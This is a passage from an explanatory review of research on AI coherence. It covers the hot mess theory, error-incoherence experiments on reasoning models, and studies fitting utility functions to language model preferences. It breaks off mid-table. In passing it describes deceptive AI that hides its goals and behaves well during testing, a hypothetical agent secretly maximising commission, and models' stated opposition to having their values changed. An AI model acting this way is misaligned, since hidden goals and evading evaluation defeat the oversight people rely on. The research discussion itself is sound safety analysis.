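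Inconsistency may not shrink as systems improve. A system that keeps booking the same kinds of journeys with more computing power should make fewer mistakes, but people tend to give more capable systems harder problems. If the number of relevant facts grows from 300 to 600, the number of combinations is squared, and a machine a million times faster would not make up for that increase. A system given harder problems will therefore become more coherent only if its methods improve faster than its problems grow.

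The amount of computation available to a system also sets only an upper limit on its coherence. A real system could fall well below that limit, because training a neural network to act as an optimiser is difficult in its own right.

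## Whether more capable models fail less consistently

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a researcher at Google Brain, proposed that agents tend to behave less coherently as they become more intelligent. He called this the hot mess theory. In January 2026 he and four colleagues published a paper testing it on language models.

### A survey of fourteen scientists

In his 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein questions the assumption that a machine smarter than humans would also pursue one goal far more consistently than any human does. He points out that humans are the most intelligent animals, yet they constantly sabotage themselves. He adds that when language models misbehave, they almost never seem to be pursuing some other clear goal. They do something badly thought out, and slightly rewording the request can change what they do.

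To test the idea, he ran a small survey:

1. Four people each wrote a list. One listed machine learning models, one non-human organisms, one well-known people, and one institutions such as companies and governments. There were 60 entries in all.
2. Five people sorted the 60 entries by intelligence.
3. Six other people sorted them by coherence.

Fourteen people took part, since one of them both wrote a list and sorted the entries. They all had PhDs or were working towards them, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them his hypothesis.

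Among living creatures, institutions and models, the entries ranked higher on average for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive.

The disagreement is unsurprising, because the question about coherence covered three things: how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. Simple things do well on the first. One commenter imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree won't pull the lever when it is thirsty, but people may still call it more coherent than a rat because it is easier to describe. Sohl-Dickstein himself raised the similar possibility that smarter entities only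 look less coherent because we don't understand their plans.

The choice of institutions could also have produced the pattern. Suppose that half of all companies are clever and half are well coordinated, with no connection between the two, and that a company becomes famous only if it is clever, well coordinated or both. Among famous companies, half of the clever ones and all of the others would then be well coordinated. Someone who studied only famous companies would wrongly conclude that cleverness makes companies less coordinated.

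*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* calls the essay's arguments reasonable but too weak to support its conclusions. That criticism seems right for the survey, which is better evidence of how people use the word "coherent" than of how intelligent systems behave.

### Why optimisers might be rare

Hägele and colleagues, who ran the 2026 experiments, also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to some rule. A language model is one, because each word it writes changes the text from which it produces the next. An optimiser is a dynamical system that keeps making progress towards a goal. Among all dynamical systems, those that optimise a fixed objective have "measure zero". Roughly, this means a system picked at random has no chance of being an optimiser, just as a dart has no chance of landing exactly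 on a line with no thickness.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* answers that the same is true of almost every interesting property. Systems that write grammatical English also have measure zero, but language models do so because developers train them to, rather than picking them at random. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, and said his point was that developers have to work for every property they want, including optimising.

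AI companies are doing that work, since they want systems that can solve hard problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein answers that they are trying to reduce errors of all kinds, and put no real pressure on whether the remaining errors are consistent. He thinks the important question is whether a model becomes a reliable optimiser before or after it acquires the right goal. The rarity of optimisers doesn't settle this, because systems with the right goal are rare too.

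The team also argues that variation builds up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it. This is true, but consistent errors also build up, and they can do so faster. Suppose a robot is crossing a field with its camera off. Each step takes it off course by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and a slightly weak leg takes it another 0.1 cm to the left. After n steps, the variance of its position is n cm², while the square of its average drift is 0.01n² cm².

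| Steps | Variance | Squared drift | Variance as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.09 |

Over a long walk, the weak leg causes far more error than the random slips. If the robot turns its camera on and corrects a tenth of its deviation at each step, the variance levels off at 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, and the drift at 1 cm. The robot is now much more accurate, but variance makes up 84% of its remaining error. So failures can become more consistent as tasks get longer and less consistent as control improves.

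### What error-incoherence measures

Hägele and colleagues divide a model's error on a question into two parts. Squared bias is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and that average. In these terms,

error-incoherence = variance / (squared bias + variance).

Consider a yes-or-no question that a model gets wrong with probability p. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the model's average answer is 1 − p, so its squared bias is p². Its variance is p(1 − p). The two add up to p, which gives

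error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p.

On any single question of this kind, a model that is wrong 90% of the time has an incoherence score of 0.1, and one that is wrong 1% of the time has a score of 0.99. Rarer errors count as less coherent, so an almost perfect model can look highly incoherent.

One reader of the critique argued that the measure made the paper's main finding trivial, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks and so a larger share of their error will come from variance. But a mistake counts as bias if the model keeps making it. On a single yes-or-no question, a higher error rate lowers the share of error that comes from variance, which alone would make models score as more coherent on hard questions.

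Longer tasks can have the same effect. Suppose a task fails if any step fails, and each step has an independent 1% chance of failing. The score is then the probability of success, which is 0.90 for a task of 10 steps, 0.37 for 100 steps and less than 0.01 for 500. The errors are random, but the longest task fails almost every time, so its failures count as consistent.

Scores can still be higher on hard questions because a set of questions can contain different mixtures of errors. Compare two sets of ten yes-or-no questions:

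- On the easy set, the model always gets nine questions right and one wrong. Its error rate is 10%, and its error-incoherence is 0.
- On the hard set, it gets every question wrong half the time. Its error rate is 50%, and its error-incoherence is 0.5.

On questions with more than two options, a model can also vary in which wrong answer it gives. If it gets a four-option question wrong 60% of the time, it scores 0.4 if it always picks the same wrong option and 0.6 if it spreads its wrong answers evenly over all three. We can therefore learn more from a higher score on hard questions than how often the model is wrong.

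### The models and tasks

The team ran its experiments in the summer of 2025 on some of the leading reasoning models of the time, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The team collected at least 30 samples per question or task.

| Test | What the model does | What counts as correct |
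|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | The right option |
| MMLU | Answers 5,700 questions from 57 subjects | The right option |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes 500 problems in real software | Passing each unit test |
| Model-written evaluations | Says how it would respond to being shut down, retrained and so on | The answer labelled as safe |

For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 samples came from three attempts with each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt, so some of the measured variation reflects sensitivity to the examples. The team usually asked the leading models for a probability for each option, so that they could express uncertainty without changing their answer between attempts.

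The main results use a version of the measure based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. The identity above doesn't hold exactly for this version, but the squared-error version showed similar patterns.

All the tests had well-defined right answers, so they leave out consistent errors that come from training a model on a badly chosen objective.

### Longer reasoning

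The clearest finding is that models made less consistent errors when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for every model and task the team measured. On GPQA, both bias and variance were larger for questions that took more reasoning, but variance grew faster. In one of the most extreme cases, a question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt.

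Models also reason for longer on questions they find difficult, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for this, the team split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence.

A critic on LessWrong pointed out that this doesn't rule out an explanation unrelated to the models. A short argument about a chemistry question might lead to only two of the four options, while a long one could lead to any of them. If so, long arguments would produce more varied answers no matter who was reasoning. The causation might also run the other way. For example, a model that gets confused early in an attempt might both take longer and reach an unusual answer.

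The team tested the effect of reasoning length directly by varying models' reasoning budgets, which control how much a model can think before it answers. On GPQA, larger budgets made models more accurate and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If long reasoning itself made errors inconsistent, we would expect larger budgets to increase error-incoherence. However, the companies hadn't published how these settings work, and the team suspects that a larger budget also gives a model more opportunity to notice and correct its mistakes.

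This suggests that long reasoning is a symptom of trouble more than a cause of it, so the correlation doesn't show that thinking for a long time makes a model a hot mess. The correlation could still be useful for prediction, since it would mean that models fail less consistently on the problems they find hard.

### Larger models

The results on model size are much less clear. The team grouped MMLU questions by how much reasoning one of the larger Qwen3 models used on them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, variance fell faster than bias as models grew, so the remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster, so the remaining errors became less consistent.

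A model can therefore improve in both respects and still get a higher score, as in this invented example:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Larger model | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.38 |

The team repeated the analysis with Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence rose with model size for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3.

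The paper's abstract says that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". The LessWrong critique calls this selective. It points out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest, and that the increases for Qwen3 look like noise. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the paper's three comparisons show a robust link between greater intelligence and higher error-incoherence. But those two are the 2023 survey and an experiment with small networks that are not language models in the ordinary sense, and the third, which uses actual language models, had mixed results.

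The evidence supports Sohl-Dickstein's more modest conclusion that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent on a fixed set of tasks, but not the original hot mess theory that coherence tends to fall as intelligence rises.

Which questions are hard also depends on the model. A question that takes Qwen3 a lot of reasoning may be easy for a later system, and larger models failed more consistently on easy questions. Whether future failures are consistent, like how much computation coherence requires, may therefore depend on how quickly people move on to harder problems.

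### Networks that imitate an optimiser

In the most controlled experiment, the team trained networks to act as optimisers. The task was to find the lowest point of a valley described by

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where x is a position in four dimensions, b is the lowest point, and A determines the valley's shape. The valley curved 50 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its shallowest.

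1. An ordinary algorithm started from 20,000 random positions and took 4,096 small downhill steps from each.
2. The team wrote the positions and steps as strings of digits, and trained networks to predict each step from the current position. The networks had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of language models.
3. Each trained network then started from new positions and took 2,048 steps of its own, with each predicted step determining where it would be for the next.

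Error-incoherence rose over the run for networks of every size. Larger networks followed the correct path for longer and reduced bias much more than variance, so a larger share of their remaining error came from variance. Smaller networks eventually lost the path and got stuck, which limited their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

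According to the critique, the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability rather than a different goal. This objection is strong because all the training examples headed for the correct point, so the networks had little opportunity to learn a different goal. The experiment shows how errors change as a network gets better at copying an optimiser, but the fear about advanced AI is that a system will learn to optimise well for something its developers didn't intend.

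Another problem with treating variance as a lack of purpose here is that the variance comes from comparing different starting positions. The networks always chose the most likely next digit, so they would take the same path every time from the same position. For example, a network in one dimension might always stop exactly 1 unit short of the lowest point. If half its runs start on the left and half on the right, its average final position is exactly correct, so its bias is 0 and its error-incoherence is 1, even though it makes the same mistake every time.

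### Combining several attempts

Averaging several answers to the same question reduces variance. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same. For example, if a model's squared bias is 0.1 and its variance is 0.3, its error-incoherence is 0.75. Averaging ten answers reduces the variance to 0.03 and the error-incoherence to about 0.23.

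The team notes that this is often impractical for a system that acts in the world, because it can't undo one attempt and try again. But a system can usually work through a decision several times before it acts. A travel-booking system could draft ten itineraries, compare them and buy one ticket.

Combining attempts can also make failures more consistent without making them rarer. If a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of 101 independent attempts will be wrong about 98% of the time. Developers who use such methods to improve a system's overall performance could make some of its mistakes more consistent.

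### Whether a wrong goal leads to consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues treat bias as a sign of misalignment and variance as a sign of something more like an industrial accident. Their hypothetical example of such an accident is an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

A commenter who defended the paper argued that a highly capable system with the wrong goal would usually know the best way to achieve it, so it would do the same thing each time. Researchers have seen this on a small scale in a video game, where an agent that was supposed to collect a coin consistently traveled to the right instead, because that was what it had learned to do. On this view, if capable models mostly fail in different ways each time, that is some evidence that they don't combine great ability with a wrong goal.

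High error-incoherence is weak evidence that a system lacks a fixed goal, because a system with a wrong goal doesn't always give the same wrong answer. Suppose a booking system secretly maximises its commission, and picks at random among five unsuitable tickets that pay the same high commission. It is always wrong, and its error-incoherence is 0.4. The highest possible score for a system that is always wrong is just under 0.5, so this one scores close to the maximum despite having a single fixed goal. Another commenter made a related point about games such as rock-paper-scissors, in which the best strategy is to choose unpredictably.

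The more serious difficulty is deception. The critique's author complains that the paper practically assumes away systems that hide their real goals. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a system would consistently bring about an outcome we don't want, so its failures would count as bias. That holds only if the failures appear in the data, and the critic pointed out that a deceptive system would behave well during testing. The only errors left to measure would be its unintentional mistakes, which could be as scattered as any other system's.

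Sohl-Dickstein expects measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do, and points out that scaling laws for a model's overall loss often hold from toy systems to intelligent models. This is a good reason to do the experiments. But in these results, the trend with model size changes direction depending on the difficulty of the questions and the family of models, so there is no single trend to extrapolate. The trend with reasoning length is much more regular, but the budget experiment suggests that we don't understand what causes it.

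### How the team revised its claims

One member of the team replied to the critique that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein said that they had put the accompanying blog post together much more hastily than the paper, although more people would probably read it, and that this was his fault. The critique quotes the original post, so it is possible to see what changed:

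| Subject | Original post | Revised post |
|---|---|---|
| Future failures that look like accidents | The results are "evidence" for this | The results are "a piece of evidence" for this |
| What variance dominates | Failures on complex tasks | Errors on long tasks, "our most robust finding" |
| Larger models | Scale doesn't imply "supercoherence" | Scale doesn't imply that errors will be more coherent |
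| Final point | Incoherent AI can still be dangerous | The method requires well-defined right answers |

The team also changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" in much of the paper, including the abstract, and the version listed for ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, uses the new term. These changes clear up much of the confusion over the word. According to the critique, the team could honestly have reported that incoherence increases with task length, and the changes also bring the post closer to that claim.

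In the ICLR abstract, Hägele and colleagues still infer that future systems are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The experiments don't justify a conclusion this strong, given the problems with inferring goals from errors.

### Related experiments from 2026

Other researchers have found plenty of variation between attempts at the same task. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) analyses a benchmark in which 22 leading models each made three attempts at 108 tasks that involved using software tools. In 515 of the 2,376 combinations of model and task, or 22%, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain these differences, because both were the same each time. But three attempts are too few to measure how often a model fails at a particular task, and we can't tell from the 22% figure whether better models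 fail more or less consistently.

Some errors are much more repeatable than others. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, sometimes with a misleading detail added. The detail reduced the share of answers with sound reasoning from 58% to 46%, but the models' answers remained consistent. This makes sense if the detail misleads the model in the same way on every attempt. How consistently a model fails can therefore depend on what makes the question difficult, and a benchmark of misleading questions might give quite different results from one of long calculations.

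None of this shows whether a model is consistent within a single attempt, which may matter more when a system works alone for a long time. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that an agent's errors tend to be correlated from step to step, because "a confused agent tends to stay confused". An agent could pick a different wrong goal every time it starts and pursue that goal single-mindedly until someone stops it. Its error-incoherence would be high, but each run would look like the coherent pursuit of a misaligned goal. In its reply to the critique, the team lists consistency within an attempt among the things it did not study.

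*How Language Models Fail* (2026) tested how well a model's uncertainty about each word predicts that its final answer will be wrong. In 14 of 23 combinations of model and test, the prediction was most accurate before the end of the reasoning, which the study interprets as a sign that the model had committed to a mistake early. In the other nine, the prediction kept improving until the end, as if the model had stayed unsure throughout. The evidence for early commitment was statistically weak in most of the 14 cases. Still, the two kinds of failure did not differ systematically in length, so a long failed attempt is not necessarily aimless.

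*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes separate measures for whether an agent gets the same result each time and whether it takes similar actions in a similar order. The booking system that maximises its commission buys a different unsuitable ticket each time, so its results look inconsistent. If it always looks up the commissions first, the second kind of measure could detect that consistency.

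## Whether language models have consistent preferences

Error-incoherence describes a model's mistakes, not whether it ranks outcomes consistently. A more direct test is to have the model choose between outcomes and check whether one utility function fits the choices. In the best-known study, the fit was good, and it was better for larger models. Later tests found inconsistencies that the first study did not detect, and little sign that models work towards the outcomes they choose.

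### Fitting a utility function to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed language models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options because some models favour one letter. Because there were 124,750 possible pairs, they asked about only some of them, concentrating on pairs whose outcomes seemed close in utility.

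Models don't always give the same answer twice. A random-utility model allows for this by treating the utility of each outcome as a number that varies from one choice to the next. In the version Mazeika and colleagues used, the utility of outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at the time, so it chooses x over y with probability

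Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose a kayak has a mean utility of 1, $10 has a mean of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The language model then chooses the kayak with probability Φ(1), or about 84%.

A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the observed choices. The means form a single ranking, so the fitted model can't reproduce the choices of a language model that usually prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The better the fitted model predicts the choices, the closer they are to following a single utility function.

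The team tested 23 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found several trends as models became larger and more capable:

- They became more decisive, choosing the same outcome more reliably.
- Circular preferences became rarer, falling below 1% of the sampled triples in the largest models. Random answers would make 25% of triples circular.
- The fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately.
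- The utility of a lottery came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes.

The largest models also chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire.

Some of these preferences were ones no developer would want. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

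### What a forced choice can't reveal

Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign that a model's preferences are complete. But a model that picks each option half the time could have a preferential gap instead of being indifferent, which would make its preferences incomplete. The question can't distinguish the two because it doesn't allow an answer like "I can't compare these".

Researchers could separate the two cases with the sweetening test, which a decisiveness score can't replace. They would slightly improve one outcome and see whether the model begins to favour it.

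When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A" regardless of which outcome was listed as A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. They averaged the answers over both orders of the outcomes, which turns "always A" into an even split, and this made the utility model fit better for a wide range of language models. The improvement suggests that these answers don't reflect a strong preference, but they could come from a preferential gap or a simple habit instead of indifference.

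Averaging can also hide inconsistency, as in this invented example:

| Choice | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| B over C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| A over C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

In the original order, the model usually prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The averages rank A first, B second and C third.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* tested how five models, with reasoning off, judged which of two moral violations was worse. Each model faced 12 sets of choices, one for each combination of six severity levels and two orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model followed some ranking of the seven moral principles at least half the time for every pair. Purely random preferences would pass this test about once in 416 sets, so the models' choices had a good deal of structure. But the model followed the ranking at least 90% of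 the time for every pair in only 8 sets.

Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, the top principle fell to second from the bottom, a larger move than we would expect if order mattered only when a model was nearly indifferent. Yet when the team averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

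### One hundred ladders

Ajayi and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took statements from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. For example, a statement about a recession might become a set of seven, ranging from a very severe recession to a very mild one. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each set was in a clear order, and 100 of the 146 sets passed.

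Each version then faced the same 30 comparison statements, 20 times each. Against any one of these statements, a ladder has seven win rates, which should never fall as the versions improve:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

The team calls this strict monotonicity, although win rates can stay level without breaking it. These sample curves show what passes:

| Curve | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p₅ | p₆ | p₇ | Passes? |
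|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 | Yes |
| One dip | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.90 | No |
| Flat | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |

Each model produced 3,000 curves. The next table gives the results for three sizes of GPT-5.4, from smallest to largest. The last two columns show how many curves had a statistically clear trend, including those with dips.

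| Model | Passes, reasoning off | Passes, reasoning on | Clear trend, off | Clear trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate at every size, and Nano with reasoning did better than Standard without it. But the pass rate didn't rise steadily with size, since Mini did better than Standard in both conditions. Llama 3.1 8B, a much less capable model, passed 60.0% of the time without reasoning, slightly more often than Standard with reasoning. Reasoning lowered the pass rate of GLM-4.5-Hybrid, an open-weight model, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

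Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, at 80.1%, but also the smallest share of curves with a clear trend, at 58.0%. Its average curve was nearly flat. A flat curve can be reasonable, since even the best version of a small windfall should lose to a cure for a terrible disease. But this means a model can score highly without responding much to the differences between versions. Part of GPT-5.4's improvement with reasoning may also come from flatter curves, since fewer of its curves had a clear trend when it reasoned.

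The lack of a steady gain with size may not contradict Mazeika and colleagues' results, because the two studies cover different ranges of model size. Mazeika and colleagues included models with as few as half a billion parameters, which may have struggled to understand the questions. Consistency could rise quickly as models start to understand the options, then depend more on other things. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that small models may become more consistent when developers train them to imitate larger ones, though they didn't test this.

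### How a good fit can coexist with failed ladders

The curve with one dip fails, even though the closest curve without a dip, which has a win rate of 0.475 for both the fourth and fifth versions, accounts for 99.7% of the variation. In the ladder study, curves without dips accounted for 93.2% of the variation on average, but only 59.5% of the observed curves passed. A curve has six steps, so if the win rate had an independent 8% chance of falling at each step, about 40% of curves would fail.

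The rate of circular preferences looks less surprising for a similar reason. Seven versions make 21 pairs, and each pair forms a triple with the comparison statement. If every failed curve had one reversed pair, a 40% failure rate would mean that about 2% of triples contained a reversal. *Utility Engineering* reports a rate below 1%, which is not far from this, especially since neighbouring versions on a ladder are much more alike than most outcomes in a varied list.

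The failures are still real inconsistencies. When GPT-5.4 Standard compared two versions from the same ladder with reasoning off, it chose the better one 99.0% of the time. If it also prefers the fourth version to some other statement, and that statement to the better fifth version, its preferences are circular. According to Ajayi and colleagues, models usually choose one side almost every time, so most of the drops are unlikely to be small fluctuations around an even split.

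### One ranking or several

Random-utility models treat inconsistency as noise around one ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that a language model may instead have several rankings and use a different one each time. They had seven open-weight models compare jokes, people to sacrifice in a self-driving car dilemma, the populations of US cities, and the half-lives of isotopes.

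They checked for strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule by more than noise around a single ranking could explain. This was still true when they held the wording and order of the questions fixed.

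However, the condition assumes that the noise is the same for every option, while Mazeika and colleagues allow each outcome its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with variances near 0 for A and B and 9 for C. The model then chooses A over B almost always, B over C 63% of the time, and A over C only 75% of the time. These choices violate the condition even though the mean utilities give a single ranking.

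A cycle of preferences is harder to explain this way. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b would usually sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

In most cases, a mixture of rankings predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking. But the rankings need not represent different values, since mixtures also appeared in questions of fact. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The evidence for mixtures is also inconsistent across studies. In the test of moral principles, a mixture of rankings without added noise fitted only 13 of the 60 sets.

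We also can't learn from isolated questions whether an agent with several preference rankings would use one throughout a task or pick a new one for each decision and undo its own work.

### Choosing portfolios and hotel rooms

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, 12 models chose between investments by answering with a single letter and no reasoning. Each investment was described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. After correction for a preference for one answer position, all 12 models always favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk. Their choices were also largely transitive, with scores ranging from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to a perfect 1 for several models.

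The models did worse when something irrelevant changed. Most strongly favoured the investment labelled with a particular letter, even when the two investments were identical. This is harmless in itself, because the investor gets the same thing either way. Adding a third, clearly worse option also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. Scores on this test ranged from 0.122 to 0.920, where 1 means no change. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in the odds, such as from choosing an investment 50% of the time to 75%.

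These results are evidence about transitivity more than about the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The "completeness" test checks only whether a model replies with a permitted letter, and the "independence" test adds options to a menu rather than mixing lotteries. A change in the strength of a model's preference between the two investments may leave their ranking the same. It is most likely to change which one the model usually picks when the model is close to indifferent.

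An agent that acts for someone else also has to judge what that person wants. Developers sometimes ask a language model how much a person would pay for an item, fit a utility function to the answers, and use that function to make decisions. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels, and found large, persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. A booking system that relied on such judgements could therefore act inconsistently even if its one fixed goal was to satisfy its user.

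### Whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer

A language model can have a consistent ranking that affects only its answers to questions about that ranking. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such rankings influence anything else. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and political policies. The fitted rankings predicted new choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944.

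The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which entry was better without seeing which outcome the sponsor would fund.

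To check that the method could detect changes in quality, Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompts in other ways. The win rates leave out ties:

| Prompt | Compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to make an effort | Does not | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

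Models wrote better when the prompt urged them to make an effort, so they weren't already doing their best on these writing tasks. They wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful. But a highly ranked outcome made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, and a larger difference in utility didn't help. Allowing the models to reason didn't change the result for essays, the only task tested this way.

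This is strong evidence against the idea that these models maximise the fitted utilities whenever they can. A maximiser would write a better entry for even a slight gain in utility, and would deliberately write a bad one to stop the sponsor from funding something the maximiser disliked. However, the models may not have believed the sponsor was real. They may also have learned to do the same quality of work whoever benefits, as a good translator would.

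Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. This is reasonable for preferences that would have to affect a model's effort to cause harm, but less reassuring when a model's job is to choose. A system that allocated medicine between countries could act on a preference for one nationality without working any harder. Zhou and Ackerman themselves cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

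### Training for consistent preferences

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, can change a model's preferences without making it more likely to act on them. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated assembly of US citizens. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, but the share of open-ended questions in which it chose its highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%.

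*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes a more exact method. It gives an investment with expected return μ and standard deviation σ a utility of

μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. The experiment trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of 0.0001 and another towards 0.0045. Consider a choice between a return of 8% with a standard deviation of 10%, and a return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. The first investment has a utility of 7.98 for the bolder copy and 7.26 for the more cautious one. The second has utilities of 9.90 and 5.50. The two copies should therefore make opposite choices.

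On investments not seen in training, the copies behaved as if β were 0.000087 and 0.00456, very close to the targets. They also got better at treating identical options alike, scoring 0.994 and 0.987, up from 0.836. But the cautious copy's transitivity score fell from 0.994 to 0.958, and adding a worse option affected its choices more than before. Training can evidently give a model a specific utility function in one area without making it more consistent in every respect.

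Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their ladder test as a source of reward for training more coherent agents. Strict monotonicity alone would be a poor target, because a model could score perfectly by ignoring the differences between versions and always choosing the ladder statement. Developers would also have to reward the model for preferring the better version when it compares two directly.

### What each side can infer

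People who expect advanced AI to be coherent can point out that fairly consistent preferences appeared without anyone deliberately training for them, and that developers can now shape preferences quite precisely. They may also be worried by the finding that the larger models in *Utility Engineering* were more opposed to having their values changed. But choosing "A" over "B" on a questionnaire is very different from resisting retraining, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't indicate that current models actively resist.

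Consistency on the ladders doesn't rise steadily with model size, and the rankings do not seem to motivate effort. Critics can cite both findings in reply, but they can't infer from them that later systems will be the same. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models of the time, and the strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in these studies. A model writing a short essay also has few ways to bring about an outcome it prefers, whereas an agent that works for days with access to money and other people's accounts has many.

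## How much coherence a dangerous system would need

No AI system can be perfectly coherent, so the case for AI risk depends on how much coherence a system would need to take control from people. Nobody has measured this, and the two sides disagree about whether preference coherence is the right thing to measure.

### An unknown pressure and an unknown threshold

Grace objects that people often name a pressure toward goal-directedness without saying how strong it is. Suppose a rock scores 0 for goal-directedness and a perfect utility maximiser scores 100. The rock won't cause a disaster, and Grace grants for the sake of argument that the maximiser would, so the danger starts somewhere in between. This table shows how many years a system that starts at 30 would take to become dangerous:

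| Strength of the pressure | Danger starts at 40 | Danger starts at 90 |
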